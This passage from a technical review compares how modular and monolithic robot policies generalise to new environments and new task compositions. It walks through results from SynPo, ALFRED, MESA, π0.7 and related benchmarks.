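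The module network did badly, although its design is the most obviously modular. Devin and colleagues had expected their modules to generalise better with a larger variety of robots and tasks, but that did not happen here with 20 mazes and 20 tasks. The module network's score on trained pairs had a standard deviation of 34 points across runs, and even its best runs only roughly matched the plain network. Each module trained on about seven of the 144 pairs, so a shortage of data may partly explain this. The comparison may also be unfair to the module network. One reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Synthesize Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments* (2018), expected it to beat the plain network and was unsure whether the rival methods had been carefully tuned.

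SynPo needs to train on enough maze-task pairs to separate the effects of the maze from those of the task. In a smaller grid of ten mazes and ten tasks, Hu and colleagues trained it on ten pairs, one task per maze. This training data is ambiguous in the same way as the heating and washing example in the previous section. SynPo succeeded about 96% of the time on the ten training pairs and about 10% on the rest. With 40 training pairs, success on the rest was above 80%.

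Hu and colleagues repeated the test in 19 kitchens from AI2-THOR, the simulator ALFRED uses, with tasks such as putting a lettuce in the fridge. SynPo scored 55.6% on trained pairs and 35.4% on new pairings, compared with 47.5% and 25.8% for the plain network and 51.5% and 14.4% for the module network. Again, little of SynPo's lead over the plain network was specific to new pairings. The version that ignores the environment scored 33.3% on new pairings, almost as much as SynPo, so a separate description of each kitchen added little when the agent could see the room.

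### New mazes and new tasks

To test environment shift and task shift, Hu and colleagues trained the policies on every pair of ten mazes and ten tasks, then introduced ten new mazes and ten new tasks. The test is few-shot because SynPo has no embedding for a new maze or task. It learns the new embeddings from one demonstration per pair, while the shared parts of the policy stay fixed.

They tried two ways of choosing the demonstrations. In the first, each new maze appears with the ten familiar tasks, and each new task appears in the ten familiar mazes. In the second, the demonstrations show only new tasks in new mazes. The success rates are in per cent, under the table's own headings:

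| Demonstrations and policy | New maze, familiar task | Familiar maze, new task | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side new: plain network | 13.8 | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| One side new: SynPo | 50.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| Both sides new: plain network | 14.6 | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| Both sides new: SynPo | 42.7 | 19.4 | 12.9 |

With the first set of demonstrations, SynPo scores 36.7 points higher than the plain network in new mazes but only 0.8 points higher on new tasks. The pattern is similar with the second set, where the gains are 28.1 and 1.1 points. With that set, the policy had no demonstrations of the pairs in the first two columns, so the gain in new mazes doesn't come from copying an example of the same pair.

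When the maze and the task are both new, SynPo's 13.5% is close to the roughly 11% (50.5% × 21.5%) we would expect if each change caused failures independently.

### Why SynPo gained so little on new tasks

The new tasks look easy to compose, because in the published task list each colour comes first in two of the ten training tasks and second in two others. Every new task is a training task in reverse, so a policy that has learned "red, then blue" has to do "blue, then red".

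SynPo cannot use this, because it stores one embedding for "red, then blue" and another for "blue, then red", with nothing to indicate that the tasks share their colours. Hu and colleagues describe their tasks and environments as "atomic", meaning that the policy learns the embeddings without any text or list of attributes. The embedding for a new task starts as random numbers, and the policy has to learn the right values from ten demonstrations. This makes the task closer to a new primitive for SynPo, even though the designer created it as a new composition.

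This explanation is an inference that Hu and colleagues did not test. It also needs a second part, because a new maze's embedding starts as random numbers too. The agent can see the walls next to it and the positions of the treasures, so a poor maze embedding may only cause a few wrong turns. The agent cannot see which treasure to collect first, and collecting the wrong one ends the episode. The plain network's result counts against this second part, because that network sees the same walls but succeeds only 13.8% of the time in new mazes.

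### A caption that seems to contradict the table

Hu and colleagues also show the success rate for every maze and task in a figure. Its caption and the supplement both describe cross-task transfer as easier than cross-environment transfer, but the table gives SynPo 50.5% in new mazes and 21.5% on new tasks. The more natural reading of the caption is that new tasks are easier than new mazes, which contradicts the table. It could also mean that familiar tasks carry over easily to new mazes, which would agree with the table.

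Averages over the cells of the figure match the table, so the numbers are not in doubt. Either the caption is wrong or the table's headings are swapped, and Hu and colleagues left both unchanged in a 2021 revision.

The rule that ends an episode after one wrong treasure supports the table, because it means a single mistake on a new task is a failure. On the other side, a task consists of only two colours and an order, while a maze has 256 cells, of which the agent sees nine at a time. In an additional experiment, the agent could see only its own cell and the treasures. SynPo still succeeded on 76.8% of new pairings, while the version without maze embeddings fell to 6.1%. SynPo must therefore have memorised the layouts in its maze embeddings, which could be hard to do for a new maze from ten demonstrations.

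If the headings are the wrong way round, SynPo's large gain was on new tasks, and the explanation based on unstructured embeddings would be wrong. Whether or not the headings are correct, the same change to the policy raised one score by 37 points and the other by less than one point.

### Why the two experiments favour different sides

Taken at face value, the controlled tests show that modules helped more with new compositions in ALFRED but more with new environments in the mazes. The ALFRED result depends on comparing the same steps, and it holds only for single steps and mainly for Pick Two.

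The designs differ in what their parts represent. Corona and colleagues' modules correspond to steps, and a new chore reuses those steps in a different order. The directions list the steps in order, and the controller turns them into a sequence of modules. None of the modules corresponds to a room, so the policy can't adapt to a new room by recombining them. SynPo has separate parts for the maze and the task, so the maze part can change while the task part stays the same, but it has no parts for the steps inside a task.

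On this account, a modular policy helps with a change when its parts remain usable and the policy can combine them correctly. Knowing that a policy is modular is therefore not enough to predict which kind of generalisation will improve. The previous section's predictions, which depend on how the policy is divided, fit the results somewhat better. As predicted, modules for subgoals helped with a new order of steps and did not improve the three shared steps in new rooms, but the gains on cleaning and toggling go against the prediction.

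The tests also gave the policies different kinds of help. In ALFRED, both shifts were zero-shot, and written directions described the new chore. In the mazes, the policies got demonstrations but no description. SynPo's result therefore measures how quickly a policy can learn a new maze or task, not whether it can handle one immediately.

### Related tests and what would settle the question

Corona and colleagues compared modular and monolithic policies on every combination of familiar and new rooms with familiar and new task types. No later study seems to have done the same, and the closest ones make only part of this comparison.

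*Factorizing Perception and Policy for Interactive Instruction Following* (Singh, 2021) presents MOCA, an ALFRED policy that separates perception from the choice of actions. In the scores that Corona and colleagues quote for whole chores, MOCA completed 28.5% of subgoals in rooms seen in training and 13.4% in new ones, compared with 9.4% and 7.4% for the original monolithic network. Its advantage was larger in the familiar rooms, although one would expect the separation to help most in rooms that look different. MOCA also uses a pretrained model that finds the outlines of objects, so the gains can't be attributed to the separation alone. These scores include no held-out task types.

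*Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies* (2019) tested simulated creatures whose limbs all share one set of parameters. The modular policy had a clear advantage when the number of limbs changed. It also tended to do better than monolithic policies under water or in wind, but in the standing-up task the monolithic baseline already kept more than 90% of its performance under those conditions. This fits the ALFRED result, in which modules helped more with a new arrangement of parts than with new surroundings, although here the new arrangement was of the body rather than of the steps in a task.

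A small change to SynPo would test the explanation for its weak result on new tasks. Instead of 20 embeddings for whole tasks, it could use ten, one for each colour in each of the two positions. Training on the original ten tasks would cover all ten embeddings, so the policy could attempt "blue, then red" without a demonstration. If success on new tasks rose from about 20% to near the 82% that SynPo reaches on new pairings, the unstructured embeddings were the problem. If it stayed near 20%, the problem would be learning to combine the colours, and separate embeddings for them would not be enough.

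## Robot policies: new scenes, new objects and new combinations of skills

The networks in the ALFRED and SynPo experiments learned nearly everything they knew from one dataset. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models instead, whose pretraining may teach them what a mug looks like before they have ever moved an arm. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the usual design. The model receives recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and it outputs an action chunk, which is a short series of future movements. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to maximise

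$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

over recorded robot episodes. Here $o_{t-T:t}$ are the recent observations, $a_{t:t+H}$ are the next actions, and $C_t$ is the context, usually just the instruction. This is behavioural cloning with a chunk of actions in place of a single one.

π0.7 comes from Physical Intelligence. Its pretrained part has 4 billion parameters, and a smaller network with 860 million parameters produces the movements. The smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a chunk of 50 actions, about a second of movement on most of the company's robots. The same network handles every task and every robot, so the core of the model is monolithic.

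### One training set, five tests

*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on both kinds of shift after training them on the same data. Its main benchmark simulates a robot arm at a table. The training set has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks, such as "put the lime in the bowl" and "open the microwave and put the eggplant in it". People recorded 1,125 demonstrations with a virtual-reality controller. A program then cut these into pieces, adapted the pieces to new object positions and joined them into new demonstrations.

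Every scene also contains objects and destinations from other training tasks, so a policy can't infer its task from the scene, which it could do in most of the LIBERO suites. Wilcox and colleagues checked this by giving the best policy randomly chosen instructions. Its success rate fell sharply, and it succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

There are five tests:

- Trained tasks, with new arrangements of objects on the table.
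- New positions, where the target objects are on the half of the table that training left empty of them.
- New instances, such as a peach with a different shape and colour.
- New compositions, such as "put the fish and garlic in the pan" after training on each object separately.
- New categories, such as "put the beet in the pot" when training included neither beets nor pots.

New positions and new instances are environment shifts, and new compositions are task shifts. New categories fit neither label well, because an object from a new category, such as a beet, changes both the scene and the instruction and isn't a new combination of familiar parts.

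The policies are π0 and π0.5, two earlier models from Physical Intelligence; π0-FAST, which represents actions as tokens; PG-FM, which is π0 without its pretraining on robot data; GR00T N1.6 from NVIDIA; and a diffusion policy trained from scratch. A seventh, PG-Bin, took part only in a two-armed version of the benchmark. These are the one-armed success rates in per cent:

| Test | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 | PG-FM | GR00T N1.6 | Diffusion |
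|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 62.8 | 46.5 | 43.1 | 30.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| New positions | 68.6 | 53.6 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 23.2 | 1.0 |
| New instances | 55.4 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 1.9 |
| New compositions | 46.7 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 0.3 |
| New categories | 26.4 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 0.7 |

All six policies do worse on new compositions than on either environment shift. New categories are harder still for every policy except the diffusion policy, which fails almost everywhere. This agrees with Kirk and colleagues, who expected a category absent from training to be the hardest kind of novelty.

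### What each score should be compared with

π0.5 appears to do better with new positions than under training conditions, but only because the ten tasks in that test are easier than average. On the same ten tasks with the objects in their usual half of the table, it scored 73.0%, so the new positions cost it 4.4 points. The 20 tasks with new instances have a matching score of 64.7%, which makes that loss 9.3 points.

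The new compositions have no matching score, because training left them out and no policy trained on them for comparison. Their average of 46.7% also hides large differences between tasks. In the next table, the last column gives π0.5's average on all trained tasks with the same sequence of steps:

| Kind of composition | Tasks | π0.5 | Trained tasks with the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairing, such as "put the apple on the plate" | 8 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
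| New pairing, such as "open the box and put the beer in it" | 4 | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| Open something, put an object in and close it | 4 | 33.0 | none |
| Put two objects in one place | 4 | 4.5 | none |

π0.5's performance barely dropped on new pairings of familiar objects and destinations. This comparison is less controlled than the one for new positions because the objects differ, but twelve tasks should have been enough to reveal a real weakness with these pairings. The low average for compositions comes entirely from the eight tasks with a new sequence of steps.

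π0.5 nearly always fails to put two objects in one place, which is the same task as the two-mug chore but with different objects. It put the fish in the pan in 72% of attempts and the garlic in the pan in 78%. If the two steps were independent, it should manage both about 56% of the time, but it never did in 50 attempts.

By contrast, π0.5 scored 33% on the other new sequence, which was to open something, put an object in it and close it. That is close to what its results on trained tasks would predict. On those tasks, it opened something and put an object in it 54% of the time. It put an object in a container and closed it 47% of the time, compared with 71% for just putting an object somewhere, which suggests that closing works about two times in three. Multiplying 54% by two-thirds gives 36%. This estimate is rough, because placing something in an open drawer may be harder than placing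 it on a tray. Results also varied across the four tasks that tested the new sequence. π0.5 succeeded only once in 50 attempts on the task with a microwave, but 40% to 46% of the time on the other three.

The difference probably arises because the training tasks include only some of the transitions between skills. In some tasks the robot opens a drawer and then puts an object in, and in others it puts an object in and then closes the drawer, so the full sequence combines two familiar transitions. No training task continues to a second object, so the robot has never started a grasp just after putting something down, and its grasping behaviour may not work from that state. It may also have learned that every task ends once one object is in place. Wilcox and colleagues did not test either explanation.

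Lack of time is a less likely cause. Training demonstrations average about 140 steps, and the two-armed version of the benchmark allows 500. If the one-armed limit is similar, the robot had time for both objects.

### Wrong task or no task

A robot can fail because it misunderstands the instruction or because it drops the object. To tell these apart, Wilcox and colleagues recorded whether a failed attempt had completed some other task that was possible in the scene. If $S$ is the success rate and $D$ is the rate of completing a wrong task, the instruction-following rate is

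$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}.$$

For π0.5, $L$ was 87.6% on trained tasks and 81.5% on new compositions, but only 44.1% on new categories. Combining these rates with the success rates gives the share of attempts that ended each way, in rounded per cent:

| Test | Right task | Wrong task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 63 | 9 | 28 |
| New positions | 69 | 13 | 19 |
| New instances | 55 | 17 | 28 |
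| New compositions | 47 | 11 | 43 |
| New categories | 26 | 34 | 40 |

With new categories of objects, π0.5 did the wrong task more often than the right one. It could move objects but often failed to identify which one the instruction meant. It also confused familiar objects, most often ones that look alike, such as tomatoes and apples.

New compositions have a different pattern, with few wrong tasks and many attempts that completed nothing. Some of these failures could come from misinterpreting the instruction rather than from poor execution, because the measure counts only complete tasks. A robot that puts the fish in the pan and then stops has completed neither the requested task nor, it appears, any of the listed alternatives, even if it stopped because the policy didn't act on the words "and garlic". The four two-object tasks could account for as many as 19 of the 43 points in the last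 column. The 81.5% therefore shows that π0.5 seldom picks the wrong object, but not that it interprets two-object instructions correctly. Scoring each placement separately would help to distinguish errors of interpretation from errors of execution.

### Do the two abilities improve together?

In MESA, a policy's rank on one test strongly predicts its rank on the other, so the two kinds of generalisation do not diverge in this sense. Across the six one-armed policies, the correlation between scores on new instances and new compositions is 0.99, with or without the diffusion policy.

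These policies differ greatly in pretraining, however, and good pretraining can raise every score at once. The composition test also consists mostly of new pairings, which behave much like trained tasks. Splitting it up changes the picture:

| Test | π0 | π0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New positions | 42.2 | 68.6 | 26.4 |
| New instances | 34.0 | 55.4 | 21.4 |
| New pairings (12 tasks) | 43.8 | 65.3 | 21.5 |
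| Open, put in and close | 5.0 | 33.0 | 28.0 |
| Two objects in one place | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The better model gained more than 20 points on every test except the two-object tasks. Better pretraining therefore seems to help with new scenes and with most new combinations, but it did not teach the robot to go back for a second object.

On the two-armed benchmark, which has 57 training tasks, π0.5 did better than GR00T N1.6 on new compositions (37.5% to 22.1%) but worse on new categories (18.6% to 26.1%). GR00T's pretrained vision-and-language part stayed frozen during training, which may have preserved its knowledge of objects that the demonstrations left out. That knowledge helps a robot find a new object, such as a beet, but not put familiar steps in a new order.

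Some changes of environment were also hard. In the two-armed version, the test for new positions changes which arm the robot has to use. Three of its tasks involve a sliding cabinet, which is on the opposite side of the robot from where it was in training. π0.5 averaged 40% on these tasks in the trained arrangement and 10% in the new one. Like the microwave with a dial, the moved cabinet changes how the robot has to carry out a familiar task.

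### A language model that moves the arms

Wilcox and colleagues also tested an agent that had no training on the benchmark. The language model GPT-6.1-Sol received the instruction, three camera images and the positions of both arms, and replied with a target for one or both hands. Ordinary control software then moved the arms there. Its two-armed scores have a very different profile from π0.5's:

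| Two-armed test | π0.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 68.7 | 41.2 |
| New arm assignments | 70.5 | 41.8 |
| New instances | 48.1 | 43.9 |
| New compositions | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| New categories | 18.6 | 52.4 |

The agent's scores are nearly flat because it learned from no demonstrations on this benchmark, so none of these tests is a shift for it. For example, a beet is no newer to it than an apple. Its high score on new categories comes partly from the mix of tasks, because that test has a larger share of tasks that only move an object. On the trained tasks, the agent succeeded at 64% of these, 27% of those that pass an object between the arms, and 13% of those with a box or cabinet. At those rates, we would expect it to score about 45% on the new-category test, which is within the margin of error of the 52% it scored.

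On the three tasks that require putting two objects in one place, the agent succeeded in 6 of 30 attempts and π0.5 in 2 of 150. The agent is worse at most physical steps but better at going back for the second object, presumably because no training data taught it to stop after one. Its 20% success rate is below the 41% expected if it placed each object independently with a 64% chance of success. The agent is far too slow for a real robot, since it typically took 13 times as long to respond as the simulated robot took to move.

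### Unseen tasks in AGNOSTOS

MESA's new compositions stay close to the training tasks. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduced a harder test of task shift, AGNOSTOS, in the RLBench simulator. Policies train on 18 tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, then attempt 23 others. Thirteen of the new tasks share objects or movements with the training tasks. The other ten share neither, so they are closer to new primitives.

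The best method in the comparison, X-ICM, succeeded 30.1% of the time with a 72-billion-parameter language model and 23.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller version scored 6 percentage points higher than π0. PerAct, which was trained only on demonstrations from the simulator, scored 14.0%.

For a new task, X-ICM retrieves the 18 most similar demonstrations from the training tasks instead of training a policy. It writes them out as text, with the coordinates of each object and each important movement, and prompts the language model to continue the pattern for the new task. To find similar demonstrations, it uses an image model that predicts how the scene should look at the end. Unlike Ferraz and colleagues' retrieval system, X-ICM uses examples only from the training tasks, so its test is still zero-shot.

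X-ICM's 6-point lead over π0 is hard to interpret because, in simulation, X-ICM received the exact positions of the objects while π0 worked from images. Some of the lead may come from better information about the scene rather than a better ability to combine skills.

The averages also combine very uneven results. π0 succeeded 85% of the time on a task with a fridge and never on one with a toilet. X-ICM with the larger model averaged about 38% on the 13 related tasks and 20% on the ten unrelated ones. This difference is expected if familiar parts help, but the two groups may also differ in difficulty. AGNOSTOS holds out tasks but not scenes, so its scores don't measure how well the same policies would perform in new environments.

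### More scenes or more tasks in training

Robots can succeed much more often in new environments when their training covers many environments. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a mobile robot on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed, in homes it had never seen. Performance rose with the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the robot did roughly as well in new rooms as a version that had also trained in those rooms, so by this measure the generalisation gap for new environments was close to zero. The chores were of familiar types, so the test didn't measure task shift.

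In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that performance in new environments followed a power law in the number of training environments. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same environment added little. Policies trained in 32 environments, with a different object in each, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments. Each policy learned a single task, such as pouring water, so this study also did not test task shift.

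Training doesn't need to cover every combination of environmental features. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing what to vary between demonstrations, such as table height and object position. When training varied each factor, the robot succeeded in 59 of 90 new combinations, compared with 22 without that variation. Only the environment was recombined, since the robot's task stayed the same.

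Policies trained on varied data don't always work in a very different environment. Wilcox and colleagues took versions of π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 trained on data from real robots and ran them in the MESA simulator without further training. The policies completed less than 2% of the intermediate steps. MESA copies the real robot's design, but it still looked or behaved too differently from the real robot's environment for the policies to work.

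Adding training tasks did little to improve performance on new compositions in MESA. Wilcox and colleagues added ten demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks while keeping the amount of training the same. On new compositions, π0 went from 27.5% to 28.8% and π0.5 went from 46.7% to 45.6%, but neither change was significant. The only clear gain was on an environment shift: π0 rose from 42.2% to 54.4% on new positions.

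The extra tasks used the same verbs as the original 70, with different objects. They added many new pairings of verb and object, which π0.5 could already handle, but probably few new sequences of steps. A better test would add tasks that involve moving two objects, and would hold out particular pairs of objects or longer sequences. Because the amount of training was fixed, the policies also had less practice on each original task, which may have hidden a benefit from the extra tasks.

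Ai and colleagues found a clearer benefit from varied tasks. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of its robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on short tasks not in the training data, although both had the same amount of data. This is evidence that task variety helps with task shift. The comparison used only new tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same data also helped in new rooms.

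### Subtasks, pictures and coaching

π0.7 also changes what the policy is told. Earlier models from Physical Intelligence received a short description of the task. π0.7 can also receive the current subtask, such as "pick up the peeler" while it peels vegetables, and a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image model with 14 billion parameters draws these subgoal pictures from the robot's camera images and the subtask. It draws a new set when the subtask changes or after four seconds.

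The context also records how fast and how well each training episode went, so the policy can learn from clumsy episodes without copying their faults. Training leaves out parts of the context at random, so the policy can work with whichever parts it gets. A person or a separate language policy can supply the subtasks, which separates planning from execution, although one network still carries out all the steps.

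Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, and π0.7 followed significantly more of them than π0.5 or its successor π0.6. The instructions came one at a time, so the robot didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

Two further tests required familiar actions in an unfamiliar arrangement. In the first, π0.7 had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when its training data included only the reverse. SynPo's new tasks were also reversals, but π0.7 has the advantage of instructions in familiar words. It succeeded only when it had the subgoal pictures as well. In the second test, it had to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, the opposite of its training. It did much better than the earlier models, which tended to repeat what they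 had learned.

The subgoal pictures also helped with a new pairing of robot and task. π0.7 had learned to fold shirts on small, light arms and was then tested on a pair of larger, heavier arms whose training data included no laundry. With the pictures, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. A new robot counts as a new environment, so this result and the fridge test suggest that the pictures can help with both kinds of shift. They made little difference on short new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones.

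Longer tasks on unfamiliar appliances needed more help. Ai and colleagues had no robot data for loading an air fryer, emptying one or toasting a bagel, and found such tasks too complex for a single request. A person therefore coached the robot with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Physical Intelligence also shows π0.7 attempting the air fryer task with only the overall request, and says the model is much more effective with coaching.

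In the product model, coaching supplies the sequence of steps, which raises $q$ towards 1, as the policy sketches did in the crafting game. The improvement suggests that π0.7 could do many of the steps but could not put them together without coaching. Skill at the individual steps also mattered, because π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly even with coaching.

Ai and colleagues then trained a separate language policy on the coaching sessions to give the instructions in place of a person. Over five tasks, the robot did roughly as well as it had with live coaching, and no one had to record new arm movements. The language policy had been trained on examples of the right sequence for each task, so this is no longer zero-shot composition.

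These tests changed the appliance and the task together, with no separate scores for a familiar task on a new appliance or a new task on a familiar one. Human videos and outside datasets in the training mix also showed similar appliances, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks are truly new to the model. They report success rates often above 90% on trained tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The lower range combines new compositions with new pairings, and new pairings were easy for π0.5 in MESA.

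The wording of the request can also greatly affect the success rate. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, an early air-fryer test succeeded 5% of the time, and about half an hour spent refining the explanation raised this to 95%. The policy did not need to change, so a low score on a new task may partly reflect a poor explanation. A score achieved after repeated rewording is also weaker evidence of generalisation, because someone has fitted the explanation to the task.

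### Separate skills in sequence

A planner can also call a separate policy for each skill, much as the controller in the ALFRED experiment called a module for each subgoal. RoboCoach, which calls separate skills in sequence, averaged 35% on four held-out routes, where a single model scored 0%. This suggests that separate skills help with new sequences, but four routes is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show whether they also help in new scenes.

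It also leaves open whether the benefit comes from the separate skills or from the planner. π0.7 did well on unfamiliar appliances with a single network for all its skills, once a person or a language policy told it which step came next. If a single model received only the overall request, it may have scored 0% because it couldn't work out the sequence, even if it could carry out each step. A fair comparison would give a single model the same step-by-step instructions, and test both designs on new sequences in familiar scenes and on familiar sequences in new scenes.
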